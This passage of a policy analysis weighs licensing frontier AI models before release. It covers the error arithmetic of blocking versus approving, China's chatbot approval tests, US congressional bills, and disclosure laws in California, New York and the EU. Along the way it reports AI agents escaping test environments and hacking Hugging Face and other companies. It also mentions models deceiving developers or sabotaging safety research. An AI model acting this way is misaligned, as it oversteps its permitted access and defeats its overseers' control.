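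Irreversibility strengthens the case for licensing before release, though it is not among Shavell's four grounds. A regulator can later approve a model it has held back, but it cannot undo an open release. The delay is valuable mainly if somebody uses the time to learn more about the model.

On Shavell's argument, the best policy uses both licensing and liability, unless lawsuits are so weak that they add nothing. The required standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires. A licence that protected its holder from being sued would remove that incentive.

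### Two kinds of error

A regulator can block a safe model, at a cost B in lost benefits, or approve a dangerous one, at a cost D in harm. If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)B and approval has an expected cost of pD. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

p > B/(B + D)

If D is nine times B, the regulator should block any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous, even if the model is probably safe. If D is 99 times B, the threshold drops to 1%.

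Now suppose that 5% of models are dangerous, and that a test gives the right answer 90% of the time for both dangerous and safe models. For 1,000 models, the expected results are:

| Test result | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 | 32% |
| Passed | 5 | 855 | 860 | 0.6% |

Only about 32% of the flagged models are dangerous, because safe models are so much more common that the 10% of them flagged by mistake outnumber the dangerous models flagged. Blocking all 140 is still worthwhile if D is more than about 2.1 times B.

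The test also helps developers. Without it, every model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the regulator should block them all if D exceeds 19 times B. With it, the regulator can release the 860 that pass as long as D is below 171 times B.

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that the model is safe enough. If the regulator had to show that a flagged model was more likely than not to be dangerous, as in an ordinary civil lawsuit, a 32% chance of danger would not be enough, and all 45 dangerous models would go on sale along with the 95 safe ones. A flag should still lead to closer examination rather than a final refusal, because about two-thirds of flagged models are safe.

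For the same reason, appeals need to be quick and have a real chance of success. Suppose every flagged model gets a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, and the regulator blocks only those that fail both. The number of safe models blocked falls from 95 to about 10, and 81% of the blocked models are dangerous. But about 10 dangerous models get through instead of 5. The change is worthwhile only if D is less than 19 times B, so for the most serious dangers, passing the second test should not be enough to permit release.

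An appeal needs different tests, and preferably different testers, because repeating the same benchmark would probably produce the same errors. If release would be irreversible, the model should stay off the market during the appeal. Mark and Scher also advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and from when, which would help settle what the developer can appeal against.

The 5% and 90% are only illustrations. Salvador finds no reliable way to put probabilities on most large-scale AI risks and asks for tests with low error rates on both safe and dangerous models. Until regulators can measure those error rates, they can use the formula to guide their reasoning but not to calculate decisions.

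### Expertise and false assurance

One objection to licensing is that regulators know too little to do it well. Ziosi notes that companies have much of the relevant technical expertise and that premature action could entrench ineffective policies. The small size of the European Commission's evaluation unit suggests that a public agency may also have too few staff for the work.

Regulators can build expertise, though, and they don't need to know how to make a product to judge the evidence for it. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, rejected the application for thalidomide, which caused birth defects mainly in other countries. The FDA oversees around 30,000 medical products and devices, far more than there are frontier models, and company fees pay for part of its work. ControlAI suggests funding an AI regulator the same way. *Radical Optionality* recommends starting with reporting rules,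 so that officials gain experience before they take on heavier duties.

Governments also know things that developers do not. Shavell extends the model to a case where the company knows its own circumstances but only the regulator knows some other factor that affects the harm. An intelligence agency that knows what hostile states are trying to build would be such a regulator. This answers part of the objection, but money and secret intelligence will not quickly produce skilled evaluators. Salvador does not settle how serious that shortage would be.

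Another objection is that approval would make people trust a model more than the evidence justifies. Salvador warns that very specific requirements can create an "illusion of safety assurance" while missing important dangers. Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from one requirement and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. The FAA approved the aircraft, and two of them crashed. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over the fraud.

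In the example above, a model that passes has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. If developers learned to hide dangerous abilities so well that the test caught only half of the dangerous models, that chance would rise to 2.8%, but users would see the same certificate.

In reply, Salvador proposes combining specific tests with broader principles, especially in the early years, and continuing to check models after release. A certificate could also state which dangers the regulator tested for and which it did not. Users already rely on assurances from the companies selling the models, so even an imperfect outside check could be an improvement. This reply is persuasive only if the regulator can inspect the model and reopen its decision. An agency that merely approved the developer's paperwork could leave the public worse off, because users would take fewer precautions.

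## Approval rules in China and bills in the US Congress

China already requires approval before a company can open a chatbot to the public, so its system is the main evidence on how such a rule works in practice. Chinese regulators mostly test what the chatbot says, whereas the main bills in the US Congress concern what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. None of those bills had become law by early December 2026.

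### Who must file in China

China's rules are in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other agencies brought them into force on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Companies and research institutes that develop or use models without offering them to the public there are exempt.

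Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Almost any chatbot open to the public meets that description. The requirement does not depend on training compute, revenue or dangerous capabilities, so a start-up with a modest public chatbot has to file, while a laboratory that keeps a much stronger model for its own staff does not.

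Under China's 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms, filing is a notification. The provider files within ten working days after launch, and the regulator has 30 working days to register complete papers. For generative AI, the CAC turned filing into an approval. The provider applies to its provincial internet regulator, which checks the documents and tests the service. The provincial office then passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision and publishes the names of approved services. Baidu was one of the first companies to win approval, and opened its Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023 after testing it with a limited group since March.

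An app that only calls a model on China's list of approved models needs a lighter registration with the local regulator. A company that builds a public service on another developer's model must choose one from the list, which in practice favours Chinese models.

The CAC counted 302 services that had passed by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year (between four and five a week), and 346 by the end of March 2025. The Measures set no deadline for the whole procedure. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that an AI company in Hangzhou had failed its first attempt without a clear explanation, asked other companies for advice, and passed on its second attempt after a process lasting months. One company's experience may not be typical. But an applicant who gets no clear reasons has to guess what to change, and the number of approvals doesn't show how often that happens.

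### What the Chinese tests measure

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. One group covers violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. Providers can run the assessment themselves or hire a third party. They also have to check samples of their training data, and they can't use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

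For the main test, the provider writes at least 2,000 questions that together cover every risk. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A second test uses at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95% of them. A third uses at least 300 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%. Without the third test, a chatbot that refused everything would pass.

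A service can therefore pass while giving 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That rate may be tolerable for biased or offensive text, where each bad answer does limited harm, but it is far too high for instructions on making a pathogen. Even a perfect score would prove little about such rare, serious failures. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 clean answers show only that the true failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000 requests.

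The tests also examine what a model will say rather than what it can do. A model that could break into an operating system would pass if it handled the listed questions correctly. Content controls and safety controls overlap, because a provider that can make a chatbot refuse one subject can usually make it refuse another. But finding out whether a model has a dangerous skill requires different questions and experts, and usually testers who try hard to get around the filters. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses weapons, loss of control over AI and risks from open-source models, but it is guidance, and companies don't have to pass a test based on it.

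Both supporters and opponents of licensing in the US can cite China's record. China has approved hundreds of services, so a government evidently can check AI products before launch without stopping an industry. But China reviewed those services using a standard set of questions, and a serious test for cyber or biological capabilities would take much longer. Opponents can also point out that the Chinese government uses its power over releases to control political speech.

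### Frontier and open-weight models in China

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI contains general commitments to support research and improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but no test that a frontier model must pass before release.

Some experts in China want frontier models tested before deployment. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, recommends dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would set capability thresholds in advance and keep the means to roll back a model or shut it down. The report defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed compute threshold. Its contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, and one of its three leaders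 is at the University of Cambridge. It expressly does not represent any government's position, so it is evidence of what Chinese companies and researchers are willing to discuss, not of what regulators will require.

Few governments could carry out that advice today. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment, governing open-source AI, or sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

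Open-weight models are a difficulty for China, where companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of strong models. The filing duty applies to services offered to the public, and the Measures don't mention weights. On that wording, a developer that uploads a model for download needs no approval unless it also runs a public service in China. Anyone abroad can use the model without the filters required in the public Chinese version.

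### What the US bills would do

American legislators were concerned about more serious events than offensive chatbots. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that one of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On the same day Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By mid-September members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

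*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out three bills: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The table also includes the original FRONTIER Act and a draft that Senate leaders have been negotiating.

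| Proposal | Who examines the models | Power over release | State laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Stronger ones survive | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block | Stronger ones survive | Discussion draft, published 2 December |
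| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government can block | Stronger ones survive | Trahan released it in November |
| FRONTIER Act, original (H.R. 9925) | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model for a limited time | Bars new state rules on the same subjects | Referred to two House committees in July |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | In dispute | Government can block certain models | Overridden | Under negotiation; no text published by mid-September |

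The MONITOR Act would make developers wait for approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it a full licensing law. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Act would still change a good deal, because officials now rely on requests and case-by-case orders and would instead have to apply a general rule.

Schiff gave his reasons in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026). He wrote that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and foreign interference online, and had failed both times. He called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard.

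The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Otherwise, a company's staff could use a model before anyone outside had examined it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November 2026 proposal for graded hazard levels, also calls for resident examiners. The examiners could use the hazard levels to decide which models need the closest attention.

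Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast the capabilities of a company's models grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues interpret those powers as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Neither of the other two bills addresses the pace of development as directly.

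Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" and cited models that had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, the one Republican among the sponsors, said more mildly that companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use. Beyer asked experts for further comments on the text, so its terms may well change.

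### How an emergency order would work

Unlike licensing, the original FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model without waiting for approval, and the government would intervene only if the danger was imminent. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version in detail.

As in California, the bill's trigger is more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later substantial modifications. The heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and spending. A large developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Counting spending narrows the gap in California's revenue test, but a start-up that spends $3 billion of its investors' money and earns $20 million would still not qualify as a large developer.

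Every very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A catastrophe here means a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control, that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Weighing benefits against risk is sensible, but the test sets no failure rate for the verifier to check, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

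If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Back to back, the two orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days.

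The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then take the case to the federal district court in Washington, and from there to the appeals court in the same city. Unlike a licensing law, the bill puts the burden of proof on the government, which would have to act quickly and might have only a few worrying test results as evidence.

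The July bill would also limit the government by making these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been in force when officials demanded that Anthropic suspend a model in 2026, and they had relied on such a risk, they would have needed a written finding, an expiry date and conditions for lifting the order. Congress would have received a copy.

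According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's November revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The revised bill is still the least prescriptive of the three main bills and contains no binding federal safety standards.

### Government testers or private ones

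Supporters of the original FRONTIER Act thought its reliance on private verifiers was a strength. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that the industry's specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government and that competition would give them a reason to do the work well. The Commerce Department would only have to license the verifiers and deal with emergencies. Technical standards could also change without a new law.

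However, competition could have the opposite effect, because a developer that chooses and pays its own verifier has an obvious reason to prefer a lenient one. The bill's drafters evidently saw this problem, since they required Congress's audit office to report annually on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry, but a report would come after the lenient assessments. The Under Secretary's power to license verifiers is a better safeguard if the new office is strong enough to use it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the July text for doing so little to set up that office. The Under Secretary would also have to write three sets of rules in 180 days.

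Government testing avoids the conflict of interest but needs public money. CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Third Way, a centre-left think tank, considers too small for systematic assessments in *Check Before Launch*. Third Way wants vetting to be mandatory and accepts either CAISI or private verifiers as the tester, as long as CAISI gets proper funding. But the government would have only about five leading laboratories to examine, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that at that scale, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. Government testing seems the better choice for the first few years, and it is the approach taken in the SAFE AI Act.

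OpenAI has proposed a weaker version of government testing. Developers would have to submit models to CAISI before release, but CAISI couldn't block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that such a rule constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI can finish its testing on time.

Anthropic also circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than under existing law.

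### The dispute over state laws

For much of 2026, the debate over federal legislation was largely about what states could regulate. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Its drafters had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. States could still have regulated how people use AI and kept their laws protecting minors.

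Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, said regulation had to keep pace "without undermining American innovation" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). His co-sponsor Scott Franklin stressed that the bill would apply to only a handful of companies. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported the bill, wanted uniform standards instead of fifty sets of state rules, according to Obernolte's office.

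These arguments are strongest when the federal rule is at least as strict as the state rules it replaces. Otherwise, the public loses protection in exchange for uniform rules for companies. Bullock (2026) made a similar complaint in *Congress Should Do Something* about the Great American AI Act, the broader draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. He considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws so broadly.

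Opponents of the override have since gained ground. All three of the main bills now leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Jacobs describes her bill as a minimum standard that states can exceed. A developer would then have to comply with both federal law and the strictest state's law. The bills cover only a few developers, all of them rich, so the cost of complying with both looks bearable.

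*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a draft bill from Senate leaders would override state AI laws. In return, companies would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the most advanced models, though a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators are John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who insists that developers work with government experts to test their models. As of September, the three had not agreed on how much power the government should have.

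### Waiting periods, bans and earlier bills

Another bill would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before their release. Cruz blocked it in September. Early access gives experts time to look for dangers, but it stops a dangerous model only if someone also has the power to refuse its release. Forty-five days is also short compared with the months a Chinese chatbot can spend in review.

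A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make the Energy Department, which has long experience with nuclear weapons, responsible for testing AI models. Developers could not deploy a covered model or publish it as open source unless they took part in the testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. As described there, the ban depends on whether the developer takes part, so the bill is closer to compulsory testing than to a licence that officials can refuse over a bad result.

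Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported in early September that their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI far more capable than people. The bill would also ban systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers could not apply for permission to build a banned system. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise existing AI. This objection concerns the precursor list, and whether it holds depends largely on how precisely the list is worded. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

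The broadest objection is that regulation itself is the danger. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration set out to win an AI race with China by removing rules it considered burdensome. The administration's own interventions in 2026 have weakened that position, because it can hardly argue that the government should stay out while it restricts models one at a time.

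### Prospects for passage

None of these proposals was close to a vote. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for the Sanders ban, a safety bill from Hawley or Kennedy's planned bill. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the original FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party, and four of the six sat on one of the committees that would consider it. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main bills with sponsors from both parties.

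Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared in October that Republicans would push through their own bill between the November elections and the new year. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the new Congress passed it in its first month, the government's evaluators and safety standards would not be fully in place until the summer of 2028.

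## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

While Congress argued about who should approve frontier models, California, New York and the European Union adopted disclosure laws. These laws let developers decide whether to release a model but require them to publish or report their reasons. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and a year later signed the narrower SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

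### One release under SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was among the first frontier models released under the new law, which by then required OpenAI to have a safety framework on its website. A large developer's framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe (roughly, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident). It must also cover the company's safeguards, its protection of the model's weights, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using the model internally.

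According to the California Assembly's analysis, the law requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. It sets no standard for how they do so. However, a company must follow the framework it publishes. It can change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

The other document is a transparency report, which developers must publish by the time they release the model. According to CalMatters (2025), it covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions on using it, how the company assesses and addresses catastrophic risk, and whether an independent third party reviewed that work. Developers can include all this in the system card they would publish anyway. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why.

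OpenAI's framework sorts models by how dangerous they could be, and Sam Altman said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said the framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had apparently released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such autonomy, only proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The California Attorney General's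 office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The case supports the law's defenders up to a point. Within days of the release, outsiders could compare OpenAI's conduct with its written promise and accuse it of breaking a law that carries fines, whereas a year earlier they could only have accused it of breaking a promise. But the dispute was about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written itself, and SB 53 lets a company avoid such disputes by writing a vaguer framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summed up the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

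### Incidents the law missed

If a "critical safety incident" occurs after release, the developer has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

California's law largely ties its definition of an incident to death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Three of the definition's four parts require that harm has already happened: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from one of the catastrophes the law describes. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour,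 in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody was hurt, and California considered the hack below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and a broader bill, thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake in choosing SB 53.

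The public learned of the incident because OpenAI published an account of it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. California's law required none of these disclosures, but they allowed officials in other states to respond. In the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, state attorneys general faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated.

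OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal defines an incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This closely matches the Hugging Face hack. The definition would exclude a model sabotaging its developer's own safety research, and might exclude a model copying itself to a rented server.

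SB 53 already covers internal use in one respect. A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 Cal OES will publish an anonymised annual summary of these reports, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. There is therefore no official public count of incidents reported in the law's first year.

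California also relies on insiders to reveal what a company leaves out. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this restriction to late amendments. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

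Safety staff are the people most likely to know about a suppressed test result, so "illusion" seems too strong. But an engineer on another team who noticed a hole in a test environment would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking rather than danger.

### What the first year showed

The idea behind SB 53 is "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned in 2024. Ziosi and twelve co-authors, led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, used the phrase in their November 2026 study of the law's implementation. They treat SB 53 mostly as a way of gathering evidence, with the state trusting companies to manage the risks for now while it collects the information it needs to write better rules.

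Judged by that aim, the first year was disappointing. It produced important evidence, including cases of models finding unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases. But the most striking evidence, the July break-ins, came out through company announcements rather than through the reporting system California had just built. The Carnegie group concludes that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, build up its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also considers some basic questions unresolved, such as how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports.

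These writers have ties to the state government and to AI companies, so their general approval of the law should carry less weight than their list of its gaps. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 California report and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at Cal OES, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

Verification is the weaker part of California's "trust but verify" approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement has to start from press reports, tips or the Attorney General's suspicions. Companies' past disclosure records gave reason to want stronger checks. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the 2025 California report, told CalMatters that only three of 13 companies his Stanford group had studied regularly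 reported incidents, and that average transparency scores had fallen over the previous year. Those figures predate the law, so they show the problem it was meant to fix rather than its results.

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets up certification for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to submit to an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Later that month, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed officials to study whether verifiers should work inside large developers' labs, whether frontier models need a tested "kill switch", and whether reportable incidents should include loss of control.

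The answer came on 18 November and went further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations under which the state, not the companies, would write baseline safety standards. Developers would undergo independent testing from training onwards. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build more capable AI. A law with all these measures would no longer be a disclosure law. But these are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Moses notes that a Californian bill usually takes effect the January after it passes, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent.

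### New York's version

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, drops the ban on deployment and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

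The amended RAISE Act is close to California's law. The two statutes require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline is useful only for incidents that meet the definition.

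The more important difference may be who runs the system. New York is creating an office for it within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and that office can write regulations. It will share enforcement with the Attorney General, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. If the office learned of a new kind of incident, it could probably adjust its detailed requirements within months, as long as it stayed within the statute. In California, even a small change to a definition has to go through the Legislature.

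Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law modelled on those of California and New York. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that such laws could become a national standard in practice, but warns that federal action may override some of them.

### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires more than disclosure. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the models secure. These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The duties have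 applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

A Californian developer could in theory comply with state law by publishing a framework that promises very little and then keeping to it. The EU AI Act rules this out by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, but it does not specify how much reduction is enough.

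The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but only the last is specific to systemic-risk models. Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework, defines the level of risk it considers acceptable, and decides whether the model is within that level before going ahead. It sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office in a model report, normally by the time of release, and should generally bring in outside evaluators. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds.

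So companies set their own standard under the Code as well. The difference is that a regulator sees their reasoning and can reject it.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties in the Act bind them either way. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance by some other means. The signatories that the Commission listed in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. (The code with more than 180 signatories that appeared in the news in mid-2026 is a separate one, about labelling AI-generated content.)

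### The Commission's powers, and their first use

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties on model providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can require access to the model through an API or other means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can call on a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine providers, including for refusing any of these demands.

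Withdrawal means the provider stops offering the model. Recall also covers copies that customers already have, which is feasible for a few known business customers but not for an open-weight model. The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding, so many disputes would probably end before the Commission takes a formal measure.

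*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This is not preclearance, because the provider has no duty to wait for an evaluation and the release goes ahead if the Commission does nothing.

The AI Omnibus, a later package of amendments to the Act, did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. It postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The postponed rules concern particular uses of AI, not the release of frontier models.

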